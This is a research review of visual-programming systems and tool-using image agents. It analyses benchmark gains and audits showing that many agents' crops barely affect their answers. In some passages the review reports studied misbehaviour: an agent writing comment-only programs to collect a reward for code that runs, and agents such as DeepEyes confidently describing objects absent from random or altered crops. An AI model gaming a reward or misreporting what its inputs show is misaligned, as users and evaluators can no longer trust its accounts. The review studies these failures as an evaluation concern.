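Some detection errors happen not to change the answer. For a picture of two children and eight muffins, Surís and colleagues show a program that divides the muffins between the children with 8 // 2, Python's whole-number division, and gets 4. If the detector missed one muffin, 7 // 2 would give 3, but if it counted one too many, 9 // 2 would still give 4. Python would stop with an error message only if the detector found no children, because it can't divide by zero.

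### What the systems scored

VisProg's main test was a sample of GQA, a set of questions about photographs that usually take several steps to answer. ViLT alone scored 47.8%. VisProg scored 48.2% with a prompt of randomly chosen examples, and 50.5% when it answered each question with five different prompts and took the most common answer. A hand-picked prompt scored 50.0%, but four of its 20 examples were added to address failures on a validation set. So most of the 2.7-point gain over ViLT depended on voting or careful prompt design.

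VisProg scored 62.4% on NLVR, where the task is to judge whether a statement about two photographs is true. Guessing would get 50%, and a version of ViLT trained on the task got 76.3%. VisProg also carried out 59.8% of a set of image-editing instructions correctly. This rose to 66.4% after people looked at the saved steps and reworded the instructions that had failed. Being able to do this is useful to a user, but the higher score doesn't measure how well the system works unaided.

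Surís and colleagues compared ViperGPT with models that had no training on the task and with models that had.

| Test | Task | ViperGPT | Best untrained rival | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Find the object that a phrase describes | 72.0 | 58.6 | 94.0 |
| RefCOCO+ | The same, without words for location | 67.0 | 60.5 | 91.7 |
| GQA | Multi-step questions | 48.1 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
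| OK-VQA | Questions that need outside knowledge | 51.9 | 50.6 | 58.8 |
| NExT-QA | Questions about videos | 60.0 | – | 63.1 |

The untrained rival on GQA was BLIP-2, the same model that ViperGPT calls through `simple_query`.

Gupta and Kembhavi went through about 100 examples per task to find out why VisProg failed. On GQA, the largest cause was wrong programs, which affected 16% of the examples. VisProg got about half of the GQA questions wrong, so wrong programs probably account for about a third of its failures there. On NLVR, the main cause of failure was ViLT, and they estimate that replacing it with a better model could add up to 24 points. The main cause in the labelling task was the step in which GPT-3 lists the possible names, and in the editing task it was the step that selects which region to change.

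Surís and colleagues had no reference answers for the intermediate steps, so they disabled one part of ViperGPT at a time and measured how far the score fell. For example, they made `find` return the whole picture every time. On RefCOCO, the vision modules and the Python operations mattered about equally.

### Where ViperGPT's gains came from

BLIP-2 can answer questions about images without a program. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) compares BLIP-2 alone with several versions of ViperGPT on the same questions to measure how much the program adds.

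ViperGPT used a set of functions chosen for each test, which gave it an advantage over BLIP-2 that had little to do with code. For OK-VQA, Codex could use only `simple_query` and `llm_query`, which suit questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge. To remove this advantage, Khandelwal and colleagues gave Codex the full set of image functions for every test.

| Lead over BLIP-2, in points | GQA | OK-VQA | Average |
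|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT as published | +6.2 | +11.1 | +8.7 |
| ViperGPT with the full set of functions | +2.1 | −3.6 | −0.8 |

ViperGPT's published advantage over BLIP-2 disappears. That advantage was also smaller than it appears in the first row, because Khandelwal and colleagues measured lower scores for BLIP-2 than its creators had reported. ViperGPT led the reported scores by 3.4 points on GQA and 6.0 on OK-VQA.

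Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the lost gain to the choice of functions. But they couldn't obtain ViperGPT's prompts, which also contained example programs written for each test. Those examples may explain part of the difference. Both versions wrote and ran Python, so in either case the advantage came from people adapting the system to the test.

They then removed BLIP-2 from one version of ViperGPT and everything except BLIP-2 from another. The next table adds three tests: VQAv2 (everyday questions), A-OKVQA (commonsense questions) and ScienceQA (school science). A language model scores free-form answers by judging whether they mean the same as the correct answer, so "riding a horse" can count as "horseback riding". The last row shows a system that uses no code.

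| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA, multiple choice | ScienceQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all functions | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |
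| Follow-up questions in English | 57.8 | 47.7 | 45.1 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 |

When the models answer in their own words, the full ViperGPT always scores within 2.4 points of BLIP-2. Its only large lead is on multiple-choice A-OKVQA, and that is probably an artefact of how each model's option was chosen. BLIP-2 scored 26.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although it answered most of the same questions correctly in its own words. Its choice was the option it was most likely to generate, whereas ViperGPT answered freely and another model picked the closest option.

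Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT keeps 84% of its free-answer score on average, which Khandelwal and colleagues take as a sign that it is robust because other modules make up for the loss. This result depends heavily on the judge. Under the usual scoring, which compares the wording with reference answers, removing BLIP-2 cuts the OK-VQA score from 37.2 to 7.7 and the A-OKVQA score from 39.5 to 4.9. They had checked the judge by hand and found it right in 93% of the cases where it disagreed with the usual scoring, but those checks didn't include answers from the version without BLIP-2, so the judge may have scored its answers too high.

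With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT keeps 95% of its performance, in part because many of its programs then pass the whole question to BLIP-2.

### Asking in English instead of code

The system in the table's last row breaks questions down without a program. A language model generates follow-up questions for BLIP-2 one at a time, and after each reply it generates either another question or its final answer. In one example, the original question was whether the food a woman was preparing had been fried. The first follow-up question was what was in the image, and BLIP-2's reply was that a person was preparing a salad. The second was whether the lettuce had been fried. BLIP-2's reply was "no", and the language model's final answer was also "no".

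The fairest comparison is with the ViperGPT version that also had only BLIP-2. The two scored almost the same on GQA, at 47.7 and 47.8. Code scored higher on the other free-answer tests, by 8.7 points on OK-VQA, while English scored higher on both multiple-choice tests, by 16.9 points on ScienceQA.

The ScienceQA gap has several possible causes besides the choice between English and Python. The language model generates each question after receiving the reply to the previous one, while Codex writes the whole program in advance. The language model can also use its own knowledge of science in the final answer, while the BLIP-2-only programs can't call a language model. Programs were also less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. With all functions available, 21% of the programs for ScienceQA failed to run to the end, compared with 1% for VQAv2.

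Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need programs to gain from breaking a question down. In their free-answer results, however, BLIP-2 did better on all four tests when given the whole question than with either way of splitting it up. These results therefore don't support the idea that code helps by forcing a problem into steps, at least for questions like these, many of which may not need steps.

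### Simpler functions, automatic examples and second tries

Even the published scores were hard to reproduce. In *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024) ran ViperGPT's released code on RefCOCO and got a score of 60.5, compared with the published 72.0. They used GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn Codex, which may explain some of the shortfall. Without the 16 example programs written for RefCOCO, the score fell to 46.7. One of those examples included the hint that a phrase about clothing refers to the person wearing it. The released code also had fallbacks. If a program failed on GQA, for instance, the code sent the question to BLIP-2, so some of the answers credited to programs were BLIP-2's own.

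Stanic and colleagues tried to replace this manual work with four general repairs. They used different vision modules and had PaLM 2, a Google model, write the programs, so their scores start lower than ViperGPT's. For RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, the score is the average overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

| System | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | GQA | NExT-QA |
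|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT's functions | 38.4 | 32.0 | 27.9 | 11.5 |
| + simpler functions | 42.3 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 57.6 |
| + automatic examples | 47.3 | 41.7 | 30.6 | 60.7 |
| + new programs after a failed run | 48.2 | 42.9 | 32.4 | 61.0 |
| + a more sensitive detector after a failed run | 51.2 | 45.7 | 33.4 | – |

The simpler functions address mistakes with left and right, or before and after. When asked for the second person from the right, the model would correctly sort the people from left to right but then take the second in the list, who is the second from the left. A ready-made function such as `get_patch_right_of` makes this mistake less likely. For videos, similar functions find the part before or after an event.

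Most of the 46-point gain on NExT-QA brings the programs up to a score that a language model can reach without seeing the video. The original programs scored 11.5%, below the 20% that guessing among five options would give, so many of them must have failed to return a usable answer. When Stanic and colleagues gave a language model only the questions and options, it scored 53.3%.

To make examples automatically, the system writes programs for 16 questions with known answers and keeps the programs that produce the correct answers. It then adds them to the prompt for new questions. People have to supply the 16 answers, but they don't have to write code.

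The third repair provides a rare test of whether error messages help. When a program failed, the researchers either showed the model its code and the error or had it write a new program from the same prompt. Writing a new program raised the scores, but showing the error didn't, and accuracy stopped improving after the first try. Errors were therefore useful as a signal to try again, but their content didn't help. PaLM 2 was worse at programming than current models, which may use error messages better.

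The last repair changes a vision module instead of the program. An object detector reports only objects whose confidence score exceeds a threshold. If it finds none, the system lowers the threshold and runs the program again. This added 3.0 points on RefCOCO, more than new programs did. With all repairs, only 3.8% of RefCOCO programs failed to run, yet the average overlap was only 51.2. Most of the remaining loss came from programs that ran without errors but returned an inaccurate box.

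### Programs that call for more programs

A long question can also lead to a long and muddled program. Ge, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Visual Programming*, added a function that lets a program hand part of the question back to the language model, which then writes a separate program for that part. To check whether a picture contains both a black skateboard and a motorcycle, the main program can be short:

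```python
def answer(image):
    picture = ImagePatch(image)
    board = picture.recursive_query("Return a bool: any black skateboard?")
    bike = picture.recursive_query("Return a bool: any motorcycle?")
    return "yes" if board and bike else "no"
```

The phrase "Return a bool" requires the smaller program to return True or False. This matters because Python treats any non-empty text as true. If there is no skateboard and the smaller program returns the word "no" instead of False, the main program counts that as true. The final answer would then be "yes" if the picture contains a motorcycle.

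Ge and colleagues compared this method with their own rerun of ViperGPT, using GPT-3.5 for both. The method scored only about 1 point higher on GQA and on COVR, which has questions about several images, and 1.6 points higher on NExT-QA. It scored 2.3 and 4.5 points higher on two versions of VSR, a test of spatial relations.

The model used the new function on only 309 GQA questions, but the effect on those was larger than it was overall. Accuracy on them rose from 56.0% to 70.2%. It was 65.0% when the smaller programs could return only text, and 55.3%, slightly worse than with no recursion, when they could return anything without the type being specified. Ge and colleagues think that most questions in current tests are too short to benefit. The questions on which the model used the function took about twice as long to answer and cost about three times as much.

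Errors in the vision modules limit how much a better program can improve the answers. Ge and colleagues examined 50 incorrect answers that used recursion and traced 52% of the errors to the vision modules, 22% to logic inside the smaller programs and 18% to the way the programs fitted together.

### Tool outputs rewritten as text

A different line of work keeps the vision modules but drops the generated program. For example, a depth estimator can produce a map in which brighter pixels are closer to the camera. Many systems give this map to a vision-language model as another image. Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* that models read such maps badly, and convert the maps into structured text that they call Perception Programs. The model reads this text along with the question, and no interpreter runs it, despite the name.

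For depth, ordinary software divides the map into a grid and records the lowest and highest value in each cell. It then compares neighbouring cells. If μ_a and μ_b are the average nearness of cells a and b, and τ is a small margin, the text states that

a is in front of b if μ_a > μ_b + τ

If the averages are 0.62 and 0.41 and the margin is 0.05, the text would state that a is in front, since 0.62 is more than 0.41 + 0.05 = 0.46. The model no longer has to judge the brightness of two patches.

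Janjua and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from BLINK, a test of visual perception, using a harder version of its depth task. These are the accuracies for two models:

| Task | GPT-5 Mini alone | With tool images | With text | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With tool images | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view reasoning | 41.4% | 45.1% | 86.5% | 48.1% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| Relative depth | 52.4% | 65.1% | 81.5% | 57.8% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
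| Matching points in two images | 76.7% | 75.6% | 94.2% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 96.5% |
| Jigsaw | 76.0% | 66.0% | 91.3% | 78.0% | 88.0% | 96.7% |
| Locating objects | 58.2% | 59.0% | 93.4% | 70.5% | 57.4% | 77.1% |
| Matching similar parts | 53.2% | 53.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 66.2% | 74.1% |

Showing the tool's output as an image often made no difference and sometimes hurt performance, while giving it as text helped in every case in this table. The researchers also tested whether GPT-5 Mini could convert a depth map to text itself, giving it five worked examples and asking it to fill in the depth values. It ordered the cells by depth reasonably well on a 3-by-3 grid, but on finer grids its ordering was almost unrelated to the true one.

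The conversion changes the content as well as the format, though. For multi-view reasoning, the software reduces a map of motion to the word "left" or "right" in each cell, which is already most of the interpretation. In the jigsaw task, the two conditions contain different information. The images show the puzzle completed with each candidate piece, while the text gives scores for how well each piece matches at the edges. People chose these summaries for each task, much as they chose ViperGPT's functions. Any errors the software makes also carry over into the text.

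Visual Sketchpad is an agent, a system in which a model works in several steps and calls tools along the way. With GPT-5 Mini, it averaged 63.7% on the depth task using ordinary tool outputs and 81.5% when some of those outputs came as structured text, which it wrote and ran code to process. GPT-5 Mini also scored 81.5% when it just read the text, so the gain of almost 18 points on this task came from the better description of the depth map, and running code did not increase it.

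### Searching for a program

Code did help in a task where the difficulty is finding a rule. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) gave models a handful of images that follow a hidden rule and as many that break it. The models then had to sort new images. In the paper's method, a vision-language model describes the images, but a search algorithm writes the program.

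The vision-language model first lists objects, properties and actions that might matter, such as "birthday cake" or "colourful", and then describes each image using these words. The search combines the words with a small set of operations, including AND, OR, NOT and counting, to form candidate rules. It keeps the rule that sorts the given images best and breaks ties by a probability that favours words common in the positive examples. Because the search builds every rule from a fixed grammar, no rule can contain a syntax error.

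Suppose there are six positive and six negative images, and the rule is "candles and a birthday cake". All six positive images have both, two of the negative images have only candles, and two others have only a cake. The rules "candles" and "cake" each sort 10 of the 12 images correctly. "Candles AND cake" sorts all 12 correctly, so the search picks it. A model proposing a rule in prose may produce "contains candles", even though that rule also fits two of the negative images.

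Wüst and colleagues tested five open models with and without the search. On CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, all five scored between 46% and 50% without the search, about the level of guessing, and between 66% and 86% with it. The set has only three rules to find, so the exact figures mean little, but every model improved by a large amount. Results on photographs were mixed. On COCOLogic, which uses rules with several conditions, three models gained 5 to 10 points and the other two lost 2 and 8 points.

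A program's strictness can be a drawback. In another set of photographs, Bongard-OpenWorld, Wüst and colleagues found many wrongly labelled images. The search looks for a rule that fits the wrong labels too, and that rule then fails on new images, whereas a vaguer rule in prose may still work. The search also depends on the descriptions. InternVL3-8B often left out the size of objects, which the rules in CLEVR-Hans3 use, and the search can't recover a property missing from the descriptions. A person can fix this by adding a function that queries size, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers did so.

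They also ran the control that studies of visual programs usually lack, in which a language model received the same structured descriptions and worked out the rule in words. Its rules were less reliable than those found by the search, so the gain came mainly from the search and not from the format of the descriptions. For Perception Programs, the format mattered instead, because little reasoning remains once the text states which cell is in front. Here, a list of everything in 12 images still leaves many possible rules to check.

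### Programs and end-to-end models

No published test appears to compare ViperGPT-style programs with the strongest end-to-end models of 2026 on ordinary questions about photographs. The closest evidence comes from narrower comparisons.

| Task | Program-based system | Program | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a described object (RefCOCO) | Stanic and colleagues | 51.2 | 33.5 |
| Multi-step questions (GQA) | Stanic and colleagues | 33.4 | 40.1 |
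| Relative depth | Visual Sketchpad with GPT-5 Mini | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Matching points in two images | Visual Sketchpad with GPT-5 Mini | 91.9 | 76.7 |
| Finding a rule in photographs (COCOLogic) | Wüst and colleagues, GPT-5 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| Finding a rule in generated scenes (CLEVR-Hans3) | Wüst and colleagues, GPT-5 | 68.3 | 65.0 |

The first two rows are informative because the model that answers alone is also a module in the program. On RefCOCO, that model is an object detector, which can find people but has trouble with "the second person from the left". A program can sort the people and pick one, which raises the score by almost 18 points. On GQA, the model is PaLI-3, a vision-language model that can already take a whole question as input, and wrapping it in a program lowers the score by almost 7 points.

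GQA itself contains both kinds of question. Khandelwal and colleagues found that ViperGPT with all functions beat BLIP-2 on questions about whether an object is present (80% to 72%) and whether it has a given property (67% to 58%). BLIP-2 won by 84% to 53% on questions that offer two categories and ask which one applies. Khandelwal and colleagues looked for a general pattern in which questions suit programs and found none.

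The depth and matching rows compare GPT-5 Mini with the same model in an agent that has extra vision tools, so the tools may explain the difference. A stronger model can also make up the difference. Without any tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched points as accurately as the agent and was better at locating objects (70.5% against 67.2%).

In the last two rows, GPT-5 reasoned at length when it worked alone, while the search used a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning. The search was about 3 points more accurate and used roughly 17,000 tokens on COCOLogic, compared with 116,000 for GPT-5 alone. Combining the search with a GPT-5 that reasons briefly raised the scores to 84.3% and 70.0%. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so the GPT-5 results support the saving in tokens more clearly than the gain in accuracy. Qwen3, an open model, did better on COCOLogic with long reasoning (81.8%)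 than with the search (78.8%).

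## Thyme and similar agents: does the cropped image change the answer?

ViperGPT writes its whole program before any model has processed the image. In a newer kind of system, a vision-language model processes the image first and reasons about it in prose. If it needs a better view, it writes code or calls a tool to crop, enlarge or rotate the image, receives the result as a new image and continues reasoning. OpenAI popularised this approach in 2025 with its o3 model, under the name "thinking with images".

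A model that crops an image and then answers correctly may not have needed the crop, because it also has the original image. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a photograph of street food. The agent wrote Python that only reloaded and displayed the same photograph, then gave its answer. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

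### Cropping with code and with a fixed tool

Thyme is an agent that works on images through code. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Thyme*, trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Its prompt includes the image's file path and size, so that its code can open the file. In one example, the question is which street a small sign names. Thyme estimates where the sign is and writes code much like this:

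```python
from PIL import Image
photo = Image.open("street.jpg")
sign = photo.crop((1550, 2650, 1850, 2750))
sign = sign.resize((600, 200))
sign.save("sign.jpg")
print("sign.jpg")
```

The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for code, which passes the new picture to the model. The model reads "N MICHIGAN AV 100 E" and answers Michigan. Enlarging the crop adds no detail, but the sign now fills a separate image. The sandbox also fixes small mistakes in the program, such as bad indentation or a crop that extends past the edge of the picture.

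Zhang and colleagues first trained Thyme on about 500,000 examples and then used reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct answers. The model soon stopped writing much of the code it didn't need. When they tried an extra reward for code that ran, the model wrote more code, including comment-only programs and crops of simple charts.

DeepEyes has just one tool. As *DeepEyes* (2025) describes it, the model gives the coordinates of a box and receives the part of the picture inside it. The request is a short piece of structured text. In the format that *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses for a similar tool, the crop of the street sign would be:

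```json
{"name": "image_zoom_in_tool",
 "arguments": {"bbox_2d": [1550, 2650, 1850, 2750],
               "label": "street sign"}}
```

PyVision goes further than Thyme by having the model write its own Python tools to suit the task. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* that a trained version scores 88.7% on V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in photographs. The model it started from scores 78.5%, but the difference includes the effects of both training and tools.

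For a crop, the Python and the JSON select the same pixels. Code has an advantage only when the task needs something else, such as a rotation, a contrast adjustment or a calculation.

### Three ways to interfere with an agent

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) audited six open models to test whether the returned images affect their answers. Only Thyme cropped with code, while DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL used a fixed tool. The five tests were V\*, two versions of HR-Bench (very large photographs), VisualProbe (open-ended questions) and MME-RealWorld-Lite.

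The first intervention switches the tools off. The model keeps the same weights but gets a general prompt that doesn't mention tools, and the software ignores any tool calls the model writes. The difference in accuracy with and without tools therefore measures the combined effect of the tools and the change in prompt.

The second test leaves the tools on but replaces every image they return with a random crop of the same shape from the same photograph. If the model tries to crop the glove, it might get a patch of pavement. The replacement happens while the model is working, so it can detect the wrong crop and try again. If accuracy stays the same, the content of the crops can't be contributing much to it.

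The third replaces a single image and keeps all the text before it fixed. Wang and colleagues then make the model answer immediately and read off its probabilities for the options. They define a gap g as the probability of the correct option minus that of the likeliest wrong one. The contribution of the image is

evidence gain = g(after the real crop) − g(after a random crop)

The tool call is identical in both cases, so any effect of merely having made a call cancels out.

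### Thyme's numbers

| Test | Tools off | Tools on | Random crops | Gain from tools | Change with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 74.7% | 78.3% | 77.9% | +3.6 | −0.4 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.1% | +4.8 | +1.1 |
| VisualProbe | 43.7% | 46.2% | 45.6% | +2.6 | −0.6 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 48.9% | 55.2% | 56.2% | +6.3 | +1.0 |

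Having tools appears to raise accuracy by 2.6 to 6.3 points, but replacing the crops with random ones changes it by only about a point in either direction. The 1.0-point loss on V\* amounts to two questions. So most of the gain can't come from what the crops show.

Thyme rarely crops images. On V\* it averaged 0.1 tool calls per question, so replacing its crops with random ones could affect only about a tenth of its answers, even if it relied on every crop. Wang and colleagues report no single-image results for Thyme that would show whether those few crops mattered.

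The 3 points on V\* most likely come from the prompt. Guo, Yu and colleagues also ran Thyme without tools, but they prompted it to reason in text and not write code. The two groups got similar scores with tools on but quite different scores with tools off.

| Test | Tools on, Wang | Tools on, Guo | Tools off, Wang | Tools off, Guo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 83.2% | 82.7% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 78.3% | 77.0% | 74.7% | 78.5% |
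| HR-Bench 8K | 73.0% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 72.3% |

With the second prompt, Thyme performs almost as well without its tools as with them, and sometimes better. The groups' evaluation software may also have differed, but a change of prompt would explain why the gain remains when the crops are random.

In the same study's real-world category, which includes V\* and HR-Bench, Thyme called a tool on 255 questions. The percentages that Guo, Yu and colleagues report work out to 181 questions that Thyme answered correctly both with and without tools, 51 that it got wrong both times, 7 that it got right only with tools, and 16 that it got right only without them. For this kind of question, then, the few crops Thyme made slightly lowered its accuracy.

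### Why Mini-o3 collapses

Mini-o3 starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Thyme and DeepEyes, but it typically makes several crops in a row. On V\*, random crops reduced its accuracy from 87.8% to 23.6%.

| Model, on V\* | Tools off | Tools on | Random crops | Calls per question, normal | Calls per question, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
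| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 | 9.1 |

DeepEyes is the clearest case of a model that calls a tool and ignores the result. It made about one call per question, and random crops didn't reduce its performance. When Wang and colleagues gave it the glove question and returned an image of random coloured dots, DeepEyes wrote that the glove was blue, with "a smooth, pliable texture", and answered rubber. Mini-o3 got a random crop for the same question, wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, and tried another box.

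That is a sensible reaction, but in this experiment every new crop is random too. The models could make at most 12 calls, and a run that ended without an answer counted as wrong. Mini-o3 reached the limit on 84.8% of the questions, so unfinished runs could account for much of its collapse.

As a control, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on V\* but made each model answer when it reached the limit, with the random crops still in its context. Mini-o3's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 36.6%, still 51.2 points below its normal score. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered to 73.0% and Qwen3-VL-4B to 69.6%, which were 18.1 and 16.8 points below their normal scores.

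Wang and colleagues interpret the remaining drops as a loss of useful visual evidence, though they allow that other reactions may contribute. For Mini-o3, lost evidence can explain only a small part of the drop. With its tools off, it still scores 82.3% from the original picture alone, so if random crops had merely failed to help, its accuracy should have fallen by about 5 points, not 51. The rest of the drop must come from irrelevant images and a long record of failed attempts. The test shows that Mini-o3's answers depend on what its tools return, but the drop is much larger than the benefit of good crops.

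### What one crop contributes

The third intervention avoids this problem because the model cannot respond by making more calls. Across DeepEyes's calls on V\*, the gap in favour of the correct answer grew by an average of 0.412 after the real crop and 0.359 after a random one. The evidence gain is the difference, 0.053, so about 87% of the increase did not depend on the crop's content.

The average evidence gain was 0.063 for Mini-o3 and 0.198 for Qwen3-VL-8B. In 64% of Qwen's calls, the gap already exceeded 0.95 before the crop arrived, so there was almost nothing left to gain. In the others, the real crop added 0.55 on average, a large effect. Qwen can use a crop, but it often requests one when it already has the answer. *Act Wisely* (2026) reports the same behavior in many open agents and calls it "blind tool-use reasoning".

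Wang and colleagues also sorted the runs into groups, calling a run calibrated if the model was not already almost certain of the correct answer, at least one crop helped, and the model stopped in time. These were 7.9% of runs for DeepEyes, 20.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 45.0% for Mini-o3, and they accounted for most of the gains from tools. That is partly a result of the definition, which selects questions on which a crop raised the model's probability of the correct answer.

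The audit covers only open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run it on commercial models such as o3, because the companies don't let them replace the intermediate images or read the necessary probabilities. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

### Problems solved with and without tools

Guo, Yu and colleagues tested Thyme and DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that writes code. They compared each agent with the same agent forbidden to use code, and with a separate model that they trained on questions from DeepEyesV2's training data without any tool calls. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of these two alternatives. For Thyme, the share was 96.0%.

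Accepting a success from either alternative is lenient. If only the agent itself counts, the overlap is about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme, based on the breakdown by test. More importantly, a high overlap doesn't prove that tools are useless. Suppose an agent solves 80 out of 100 problems with tools, and only 75 of those 80 without them. The overlap is 94%, but the tools still raise its score by 5 points.

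The scores themselves are more informative. These are five of the 15 tests:

| Test | Thyme with tools | Thyme without | DeepEyesV2 with tools | DeepEyesV2 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 82.7% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| TreeBench (complex scenes) | 38.8% | 37.5% | 41.5% | 33.1% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 87.7% | 87.2% | 88.1% | 83.3% |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 47.3% | 41.6% | 52.2% | 48.6% |
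| WeMath (mathematics) | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.8% | 43.1% |

DeepEyesV2 gains 8.4 points on TreeBench and loses 5.3 on WeMath, so its tools seem to help on one test and hurt on the other. Thyme's largest difference, on MathVerse, must again come mostly from the prompt, because it amounts to more than 200 questions and Thyme called a tool on only 123 questions across all six mathematics and logic tests.

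Of those 123 questions, Thyme answered 27 correctly only with tools and 4 correctly only without them, the opposite of its record with photographs. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that code helps more with calculating than with cropping images.

The researchers also edited finished runs of DeepEyesV2 and had it answer again. When they kept its code but erased what the code had returned, it scored 83.8% on V\*, slightly above its normal 82.2%. When they kept the returned result but deleted the code, its ChartQA score fell from 88.1% to 80.2%. This may mean that calling a tool matters more to this model than the result. But an image that appears without any request is unlike anything in its training, which could also explain the drop.

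### Gains that come from training

Agents like these do score well above the models they started from, and the improvement needs an explanation. Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model along the way with its tool switched off. Its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so the model got much better at answering from the whole picture while it was training with crops. Similarly, the separate model that Guo, Yu and colleagues trained without tools reached 83.2% on V\*, a point above DeepEyesV2.

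Meanwhile, DeepEyes became worse at reporting what was in its crops. When Zhao and colleagues replaced its first crop with one that didn't contain the object in question, the released model claimed to see the object in 98.8% of cases. In the repeated training run, that rate rose from 51.7% to 100%. Another agent, CodeV, was rewarded in training for cropping the right region, yet it denied seeing the object in 87.9% of the crops that did contain it.

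Both Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward is to blame. If a model can answer a training question from the whole picture, it earns the same reward whether it uses the crop or ignores it. Wang and colleagues leave this as a hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy, which is to train only on questions where a crop helps:

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the whole picture alone ≥ δ

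Here δ is the minimum improvement. They measured both accuracies on the current version of the model, so they removed a question once the model could answer it without zooming. They also added unanswerable questions and a reward for skipping the tool when the model didn't need it.

The FaithTWI model correctly reported whether the object was present in 94.5% of the replaced crops. On HR-Bench 8K, it scored 77.3% with its tool and 71.5% without. A version trained on the same kind of data without any tool scored 70.6%. The gains of 5.8 and 6.7 points are similar, so neither an unfamiliar prompt nor better training easily explains them. Cropping can therefore help a model of this size if training encourages it to use the cropped image.

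### Whether the tests leave anything for tools to do

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thinking with Programming Vision* that V\* and HR-Bench are poor tests of tools because a model can answer most of the questions just by looking. They put the usual gain from tools at 2 to 5% and say that reinforcement learning without tools can match it, but they don't count how many problems a model solves both with and without tools.

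*Thinking Once Is Enough* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that the necessary detail is often in the model from its first pass over the image but gets lost among other image information. The method makes no crops and needs no training. Partway through the model's layers, it selects the parts of the image most relevant to the question, adds a coarse summary of the background, and passes only these to the later layers. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores by 9.9 points on V\*, 4.6 on HR-Bench 4K and 5.5 on HR-Bench 8K. The method can't recover detail that the model never took in, and Mao and colleagues still consider cropping useful in those cases.

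The objection explains a good deal about V\*, where all six audited models score above 80% without tools. It works less well for VisualProbe, where they score between 29.7% and 43.7% without tools, so a lack of hard questions can't explain why Thyme's tools added only 2.6 points there. Mini-o3 gained 21.3 points from its tools on the same test. That figure probably overstates their benefit, because Mini-o3's own developers made the test and the model does worse than DeepEyes when its tools are off, but its 55.0% with tools is still the best score of the six.

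Guo, Hong and colleagues built tests that make tools more necessary by rotating or mirroring the images. A single line of code can undo these changes exactly, but a model reads the altered text badly. On OCRBench, a test of reading text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 86.4% to 17.0% when the images were flipped vertically. CodeVision, the agent they trained from it, scored 67.4% on the flipped images. On MVToolBench, which combines tiny text with a rotated or mirrored image, the original model scored 18.1% and CodeVision scored 60.1%.

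In one run, CodeVision mirrored a picture that it should have rotated, recognised the mistake from the returned image and corrected it. Python had raised no error, so the returned image was the only feedback that could help. Being able to write the code isn't enough if the model doesn't recognise that the picture needs it. Thyme can write the same operations, and its training included rotated pictures, but it scored 13.3% on the flipped text and 24.2% on MVToolBench.

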